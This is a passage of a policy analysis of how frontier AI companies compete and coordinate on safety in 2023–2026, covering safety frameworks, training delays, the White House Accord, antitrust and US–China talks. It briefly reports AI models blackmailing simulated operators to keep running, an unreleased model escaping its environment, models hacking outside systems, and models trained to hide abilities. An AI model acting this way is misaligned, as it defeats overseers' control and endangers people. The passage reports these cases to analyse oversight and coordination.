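Anyone arguing that the clause now applies would most likely point to Anthropic, which has the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's index and some of the strongest models. In September 2026, people at OpenAI were already speaking of AGI's arrival. But OpenAI could reply that its own models are about as strong, so Anthropic is not clearly going to build AGI first. It could also argue that a project graded D+ for existential safety is not safety-conscious. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that month, would agree about the safety record.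 He wrote in a post quoted by Axios that "neither company is acting responsibly." Not For Private Gain says only that OpenAI's mission might require it not to compete under certain circumstances.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

A safety framework is a document in which a company lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and the precautions it will take if a model has them. Anthropic published the first well-known one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle, whatever its rivals did. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

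By the spring of 2025, all three leading American developers had made wider exceptions. In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote saying that if a rival passes a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic would also acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures in its framework "may depend" on whether other developers adopt similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

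| Promise | What the company would do | When the promise weakens | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Stop competing with a careful project close to AGI, and help it | OpenAI judges that no such project exists | Unilateral |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause training if safety measures fall behind | A reckless actor creates an extreme emergency | Unilateral, with a narrow exception |
| Anthropic, 2024 | The same | A rival passes a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards | Partly conditional |
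| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Apply recommended security and deployment measures | Other developers do not adopt similar ones | Conditional |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Put safeguards in place before releasing high-risk models | A rival releases a high-risk system without them | Partly conditional |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Report on risks, match rivals' safety efforts, and delay development if the danger is significant | For the delay, Anthropic is not in the lead | Mixed |

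Anthropic justified its 2024 exception by arguing that its own model would add little danger if a rival's was already just as dangerous. This is a good argument about misuse, since someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one unguarded model, but a poor one about loss of control, since each AI can escape separately. If one model has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a second with the same independent risk raises the total to 19 percent, and five such models raise it to 41 percent.

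Google DeepMind reasoned that its precautions would protect society only if every relevant developer had similar ones. This makes sense for a company deciding how much to spend on security, but it gives each company an excuse to wait for the others. These exceptions could also let one careless release weaken safeguards across the industry. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival limits how far its own safeguards would fall, but the least careful company would still determine how strict the others are.

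The commitments in these frameworks also differ from the promises that help in a prisoner's dilemma, which are offers to hold back if the other side does. OpenAI's 2025 clause allows it to take fewer precautions if a rival is careless, but it doesn't offer to take more if a rival is careful, so the clause gives rivals no incentive to improve their own safety.

The central pledge of Anthropic's 2023 policy was never to train a model unless the company could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic gave up that pledge in February 2026, according to *Competition*, a Frontier Voices web page on relations between the leading AI companies. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic promised more openness about risks and separated what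 it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It would still delay development if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe significant.

Chris Painter of METR told TIME he feared that replacing fixed tripwires with broader judgements could let danger grow gradually without setting off an alarm. Another problem is that Anthropic kept its old pledge only until the company found it too burdensome. Anthropic gave up nothing by promising to pause in 2023, when models were far from the most dangerous thresholds. If a company can rewrite a promise as its models approach those thresholds, rivals have little reason to rely on it.

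### The "race to the top"

Amodei (2026) thinks competition can also push companies towards safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes three ways a careful company can influence the others. Rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes. Its good practices attract skilled people, so rivals copy those practices to compete for staff. The company also helps the public oversee the industry by publishing detailed analyses of the risks.

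In recruitment, for example, he asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

Amodei says the race to the top is not an attempt to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe one. It differs from the plan Dai attributed to Yudkowsky's institute, which required a careful team to finish first. Anthropic could influence its rivals even from second place. But Amodei admits a company has more influence when it leads, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

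In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top on standards, and so draws others into both races. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the second race justifies the first. He likes that Anthropic's practices help it recruit, but worries that candidates may name a practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

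The formula for the overall chance of a good outcome, *r* + P(*W*) × (*g* − *r*), can make this disagreement more exact. Suppose that without Anthropic, the winner's AI would turn out well 20 percent of the time. Anthropic joins, has a 25 percent chance of winning, and would build an AI that turns out well half the time. If its rivals don't change, the overall chance rises to 27.5 percent. If they copy its practices and improve from 20 to 25 percent, it rises to about 31 percent. But if the faster race makes them cut corners and they fall to 10 percent, the overall chance is 20 percent, the same as without Anthropic. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured whether the copying or the corner-cutting has the larger effect.

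The practice of publishing a safety framework has spread among AI companies. Anthropic published one first, OpenAI did so three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments and outside researchers were asking for such documents at the time, so Anthropic's example was at most one of the causes.

A more recent case is embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to having them. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements include a secure workspace on the company's premises, interviews with employees, a procedure for disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

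OpenAI's announcement came about two months after Anthropic's pledge, as the race to the top would predict. But OpenAI had other reasons to invite inspectors. It had just had a serious accident and had already let outsiders investigate it, and the White House was encouraging the practice.

Within about six months, three companies added exceptions to their commitments that apply if a rival is careless. Companies may copy weaker commitments as readily as stronger ones, though each of the three may have reached the same conclusion independently.

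Customers do not always reward caution either. In February 2026 the US Department of War blacklisted Anthropic because it would not give the military unlimited use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Altman told his staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, and 70 OpenAI employees signed an open letter of solidarity. According to Frontier Voices, OpenAI made its own deal with the department the same week, on terms the department had refused to offer Anthropic. The sympathy from OpenAI's staff is what Amodei's account would lead us to expect, but Anthropic still lost a very large customer.

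### Slowing down in 2026

OpenAI was the first of the two companies to slow down. In August 2026 it paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that the company was also slowing the release of new models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports a training delay in September that had a similar cause and may be the same pause.

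In an interview Fortune released on 12 September, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year. He explained that it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The decision may make restraint easier, because a private company doesn't have to explain a slow quarter to stock-market investors. But it doesn't slow research by itself, and OpenAI can still raise money privately.

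Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Its main purpose was to gain time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

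Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it internally in research to make later models more capable.

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because the leading companies are so close together. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, instead measured delay by how much later AI would reach certain milestones with a policy than without it. His forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, estimates this with a computer model of how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. Because the inputs are very uncertain, the estimates vary widely, and the group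 reports the median.

| Policy | Median delay according to the AI Futures Project |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days instead | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

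Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. The figure is small because Anthropic postponed a training run without stopping its research. Its staff and existing models can keep looking for improvements to use in the run that starts in January. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it recurs with every new model and slows each one's contribution to building the next.

The estimates assume that the waiting periods stay in force the whole time AI is taking over AI research. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has promised only an experiment. If a rival with no waiting period took the lead, Anthropic's wait would delay its own models but not the first dangerous one.

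Amodei and Lifland can both be right. A company that releases its next model six weeks late may lose customers to a rival even if the delay sets its research back only a few days. Anthropic's technical lead may therefore shrink by less than six weeks. Postponing dangerous capabilities was not the delay's main purpose. If Anthropic uses the time to protect its weights from thieves, or to train the next model with better values, the benefit could be much larger than that of three extra days.

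ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, Anthropic could stop all work for six weeks every year and still progress almost 1.8 times as fast as before.

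### How far self-interest explains it

The companies had a political reason to look cautious. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. When Altman and the other leading chief executives endorsed pacing, congressional elections were less than two months away and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, they would show that their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that suited them.

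Anthropic's delay, eleven weeks later, is some evidence against Sacks's suspicion, but it also served the company's commercial interests. A model's weights are the company's most valuable product, so Anthropic would want to protect them from theft even if it cared only about money. Better alignment also makes an AI agent easier to sell. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

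The pause in releases is harder to explain by self-interest, since Anthropic gives up revenue while rivals keep selling. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

The companies' leaders mostly want someone else to impose the larger restraints. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. That is roughly four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic has adopted while its rivals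 are not bound by one.

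## What rivals have agreed with one another

AI companies had been making joint promises about safety for three years before Amodei asked for a common waiting period. Those promises covered tests, audits and shared information, but none limited how fast a company could build its next model.

### Early joint steps

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and in March 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, new threats and worrying capabilities. A company that warns a rival about a new jailbreak loses little and may get a warning in return.

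At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, signed alongside American ones. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance or punishing violations. In 2025 METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese. By April of that year, the three leading American developers had written exceptions into their frameworks that let them relax their safeguards if a rival was careless.

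In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All the models were already on sale. Each company gave the other API access, as it does for customers, but relaxed some of the outer safeguards so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Neither showed the other its weights, training methods or unreleased models.

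That August, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of their tests on each other's models. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often and were wrong more often. Anthropic judged o3 at least as well behaved as its own models overall, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with simulated misuse, including biological weapons. In Anthropic's tests, every model from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator to keep itself running. Each company had good reason to look hard for faults in its rival's models, and each also reported faults in its own.

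At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking terms that forbid customers to build competing products. Anthropic said it would keep access open for safety testing. The two companies could still cooperate during a commercial dispute, as long as they were sharing models that anyone could already buy.

### From the employees' statement to the September essay

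In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes its central request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The employees asked for the means to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, and they asked the government for this although their own employers could have acted sooner.

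In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework under which the government can review frontier models. The administration decided not to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), so outsiders do not know which models it covers or what thresholds it sets. Smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. Without the text, the public also can't tell whether a company is keeping to the framework.

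Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because the models of the time were too weak to show how a dangerous AI might behave. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 developers had models worth studying, and Amodei proposed three steps to give them time to do it:

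1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

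Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei called that step the key to verifying any later promise about pace, and said the steps need not come strictly in order.

According to Berkowitz, the other leaders responded within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Journalists also reported safety talks among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three most closely matched companies.

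The rivals agreed on a direction, but no company named a rate of progress that it would accept if the others did. The only specific promise from that weekend concerned evaluators. Altman called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with executives from six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, did not sign, nor did any Chinese company.

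The Accord requires four layers of control. Most of its text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

| Layer | What each company has to do | What the Accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they do not hack other systems | How much danger is too much |
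| Internal checks | Give a team the power to confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | What happens if executives overrule the team |
| Outside checks | Bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the controls | How much the auditor may see, and whether the public learns the result |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any faults | What happens if the committee does nothing |

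The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards as their models improve. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. It sets no penalty for violations, and a company could comply fully while training its next model as fast as its computers allowed.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He said that about ten people would watch over it and that he would name someone to oversee it. A few days later, Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the Director of National Intelligence would head a new body whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. Bessent had said in September that the United States could not pause.

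The signatories understood the document differently. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Some companies were already taking many of the steps or had already promised to, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that anyone should put so much faith in self-policing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, said only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the danger.

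According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This shows why the outside layers matter. People at OpenAI had already noticed the danger, so another internal team might not have helped. An auditor who reports to independent directors might have, if the directors could and would overrule the executives.

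### Competition law

Amodei warned in his essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The main difficulty is American antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If three companies agreed to release new models only once a year, a court might consider them a cartel because their customers would get less than they would under competition.

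Good intentions are a weak legal defence for rivals who agree to limit competition. An American engineers' society barred its members from competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that argument and said that anyone who thinks competition harms an industry should ask Congress for an exemption.

The law also guards against agreements that make the public less safe. In 1969 the US government sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled without admitting the conspiracy. An AI cartel could likewise agree on a weak safety standard so that its members didn't have to compete to meet a stronger one.

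Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. He and Amodei could both be right, because the legal risk depends on what companies agree to do. A company may delay its own model, and a rival that sees this may independently do the same. Companies can test each other's products and lobby together for a law. Exchanging release dates or jointly limiting research would be much riskier.

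Under antitrust law, a conditional commitment, such as an offer to slow down if a rival does the same, can look like an invitation to collude. The Federal Trade Commission has brought cases over invitations to raise prices even when the rival did not accept. A law that sets a common limit removes this risk, which helps explain why the companies' leaders keep asking for one.

### Disagreement over what to limit

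Even with an exemption, the companies would have to decide what to slow. The AI Futures Project describes several options, which would affect companies differently.

| What to limit | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All improvement of frontier models | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers until training may resume | Staff can prepare data and better methods for the day it resumes |
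| Computing power for research | At least 70 percent serves customers and 25 percent goes to published safety research | Safety research can also make models more capable |
| The AI that companies use for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors have to decide which uses count as research |
| Estimated danger | Each company stays below a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe a month | Assessors have to estimate a risk that nobody has measured |

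The limits would leave companies only 5 percent of their computing power for making models more capable. But companies could keep earning from customers, which makes the limits easier to accept. The limits also treat all companies alike, whereas a government could use a disputed estimate of danger to punish a company it disliked. That is a realistic concern after the Department of War's treatment of Anthropic.

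A limit on risk has the advantage of slowing companies only where there is danger. A company could meet it with a safer design or better monitoring instead of a delay. The 1 percent figure comes from the same worked example in which racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of disaster. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month for a year and a half, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 42 percent. The project itself calls such a threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

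Lifland reports a related disagreement with Amodei, who prefers to block models that become too capable without matching improvements in safety. Lifland's group puts more hope in caps on the computing power used for research. Both like waiting periods before companies use new models for research, but Lifland wants them longer than 60 to 90 days.

The need for profit makes every option harder, because even a delay that applied equally to every company would postpone the revenue they need to pay for their data centres. Shortly before the Accord, Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report that Basu cites.

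People also suspect the motives of anyone who proposes a limit. Sacks accuses leading companies of regulatory capture, saying they want expensive rules because they can afford to follow them and newcomers can't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares some of this suspicion but draws the opposite conclusion. He accepts that commercial competition leads to dangerous choices, notes that Amodei's company is winning the race, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Sacks's approval of the Accord fits his view, since a voluntary pact puts no burden on companies that haven't signed it.

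### How far the United States can slow down alone

Berkowitz quotes Amodei as saying that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian states. If democracies slow down for longer than that lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Epoch AI estimates the average gap at about seven months, which would be the limit. Amodei thinks developers need an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. Getting that much time would require either a larger lead, which he hopes to get from export controls on chips, or some Chinese restraint.

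If American companies slowed down, their lead over Chinese companies might last longer than its current length. The AI Futures Project points out that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Nobody knows how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from copying, but suppose it is half. If American progress stopped and there was soon nothing new to copy, Chinese developers would advance at half their former speed, and a seven-month lead would last 14 months.

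Lifland argues that this kind of slowdown is still too short. He believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, then negotiate hard. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that developers can build it safely. The disagreement is largely about how long alignment will take, which nobody can yet measure. In *AISN #83*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a new public movement, Team Human, that also demands an international agreement to slow AI.

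Amodei has ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles without removing either side's deterrent. But inspectors would find research much harder to measure than missiles.

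The United States and China have so far agreed only on relatively easy matters. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Such a channel could stop one side from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, but both would still be free to race each other in developing AI.

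Trump showed little interest in going further. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said the following week, according to Rugaber and colleagues. He described the race as having a winner, a loser and no second place. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) covers his refusal to cooperate more broadly.

In Carlsmith's high-danger example, a country that is ahead needs more assurance before it will hold back. When both countries are equally likely to win, each needs to be 57 percent confident of the other's restraint. A country that is certain to win any race needs to be at least 72 percent confident, because it can get 50 by racing whatever its rival does. It would still prefer mutual restraint, worth 63, to a certain victory with a 50 percent chance of extinction. In the low-danger example, racing alone is worth 90 and restraint only 69.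 A leading country that thinks the danger is small therefore has no selfish reason to negotiate, even with a rival that is sure to keep its word.

### What Chinese developers appear to think

Berkowitz writes that nobody in China was having the same "we'd-better-stop moment" as the American companies. Zhipu's signature in Seoul is one sign of willingness to accept common standards. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, also signed safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. But signing required little of them, and none of those three got more than a D- in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 grades.

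Chinese scientists have sometimes gone further. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, the country's best-known computer scientist, joined Western researchers in proposing that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This proposal is close to Amodei's idea of a limit on recursive self-improvement, but Yao does not run an AI company and so cannot commit one to such a limit.

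China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025. The proposal shows that China is interested in writing international rules, which is compatible with Rendall and colleagues' view that China is not racing towards superintelligence. It does not show that China would accept foreign inspectors or slow its companies while they were behind. A country that is behind may think a freeze would make its disadvantage permanent.

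### Checking compliance

An embedded evaluator has an office, an access badge and a company laptop, and can notice things that a company would not mention to an occasional visitor. Amodei took the idea partly from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. By the end of November, evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and OpenAI had announced its own arrangements. Both companies invited the evaluators in and could ask them to leave, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors.

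Quick detection matters in the repeated game described earlier, in which a company gains by cheating if the race is likely to end before its rival finds out. Suppose the race has a 10 percent chance of ending each month. With the payoffs in that example, a company gains by cheating if it can hide the violation for 11 months, but does better by keeping the agreement if evaluators would expose it within a month.

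To check whether a company is obeying limits on computing power, evaluators would need to know what its chips are doing. The AI Futures Project describes some ways a company might cheat. For example, a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data on the computers reserved for customers, then buy the data back. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations, and would have auditors with deep access check the records.

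Telling safety research from other research is harder, because one experiment may serve both. The project therefore proposes that companies publish their results. A company that used its safety allowance to make its models more capable would gain little, because it would bear the full cost and have to share the results with every competitor. Some code would have to stay secret, and the project suggests starting with only 5 percent of computing power and raising the share if the scheme works. Auditors would also test unreleased models and look for signs that a company had trained a model to hide its abilities.

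Inspectors could check an agreement between countries by counting chips and visiting data centres. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute based a draft treaty on such checks in November 2025. Lifland cites the treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, as one possible model for a deal. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and allow monitoring of its use.

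The small size of that cluster limits what a cheat could do below it. Sixteen such chips, running at 40 percent of their top speed, would need about five years to reach the treaty's ceiling. But if the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, a run at the ceiling five years from now would match one that needs about 180 times as much computing power today. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

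The ban on research makes the treaty far more burdensome. Governments would have to forbid scientists to pursue some ideas and monitor them closely enough to detect violations. People could keep using existing AI, but during the halt they would give up any benefits to medicine and growth that more capable systems might have brought. The researchers think their plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now. They concede that better methods could weaken it and that the political will for it does not exist.

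### Common rules without an agreement

State governments in the United States can bind rivals that do not trust each other. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, making the outside check in the Accord a legal duty.

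These laws set minimum requirements that a careless company cannot escape by refusing to sign an agreement, and no company has to trust another's word. The penalties are small, though. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. That would hardly deter a company that expected to gain months on its rivals. The three laws also regulate documents, reports and audits rather than the speed of development, and Congress could override them.

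### When rivals agreed and when they did not

Cooperation has been easiest where it gave a rival little advantage. Askell and colleagues would call this low exposure.

| Joint step | What favoured it | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The dangerous thresholds seemed far off, and each company set its own | Checks and penalties |
| Tests between OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Only two companies took part, with models already on sale | Access to unreleased models |
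| September endorsements, 2026 | A serious accident had made a shared disaster easier to imagine | A specific limit |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Companies were already taking many of the steps | Penalties and a limit on speed |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | Both countries would suffer from a misunderstanding | Any limit on development |

Fear made a difference in 2026. The companies' leaders endorsed a slower pace only after the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's public warning as he left Anthropic. This fits the theory that a more frightening danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But political pressure rose in the same weeks, so fear may not have been the only cause.

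In an assurance game, each side also needs to believe that the other will hold back. Evaluators are beginning to provide that assurance among the American companies, but nobody provides it between the United States and China. The American companies are also few, and they are subject to one government that could legalise and enforce a joint limit. They have asked for such a limit, but the president who would have to sign it into law promised on the day of the Accord never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.
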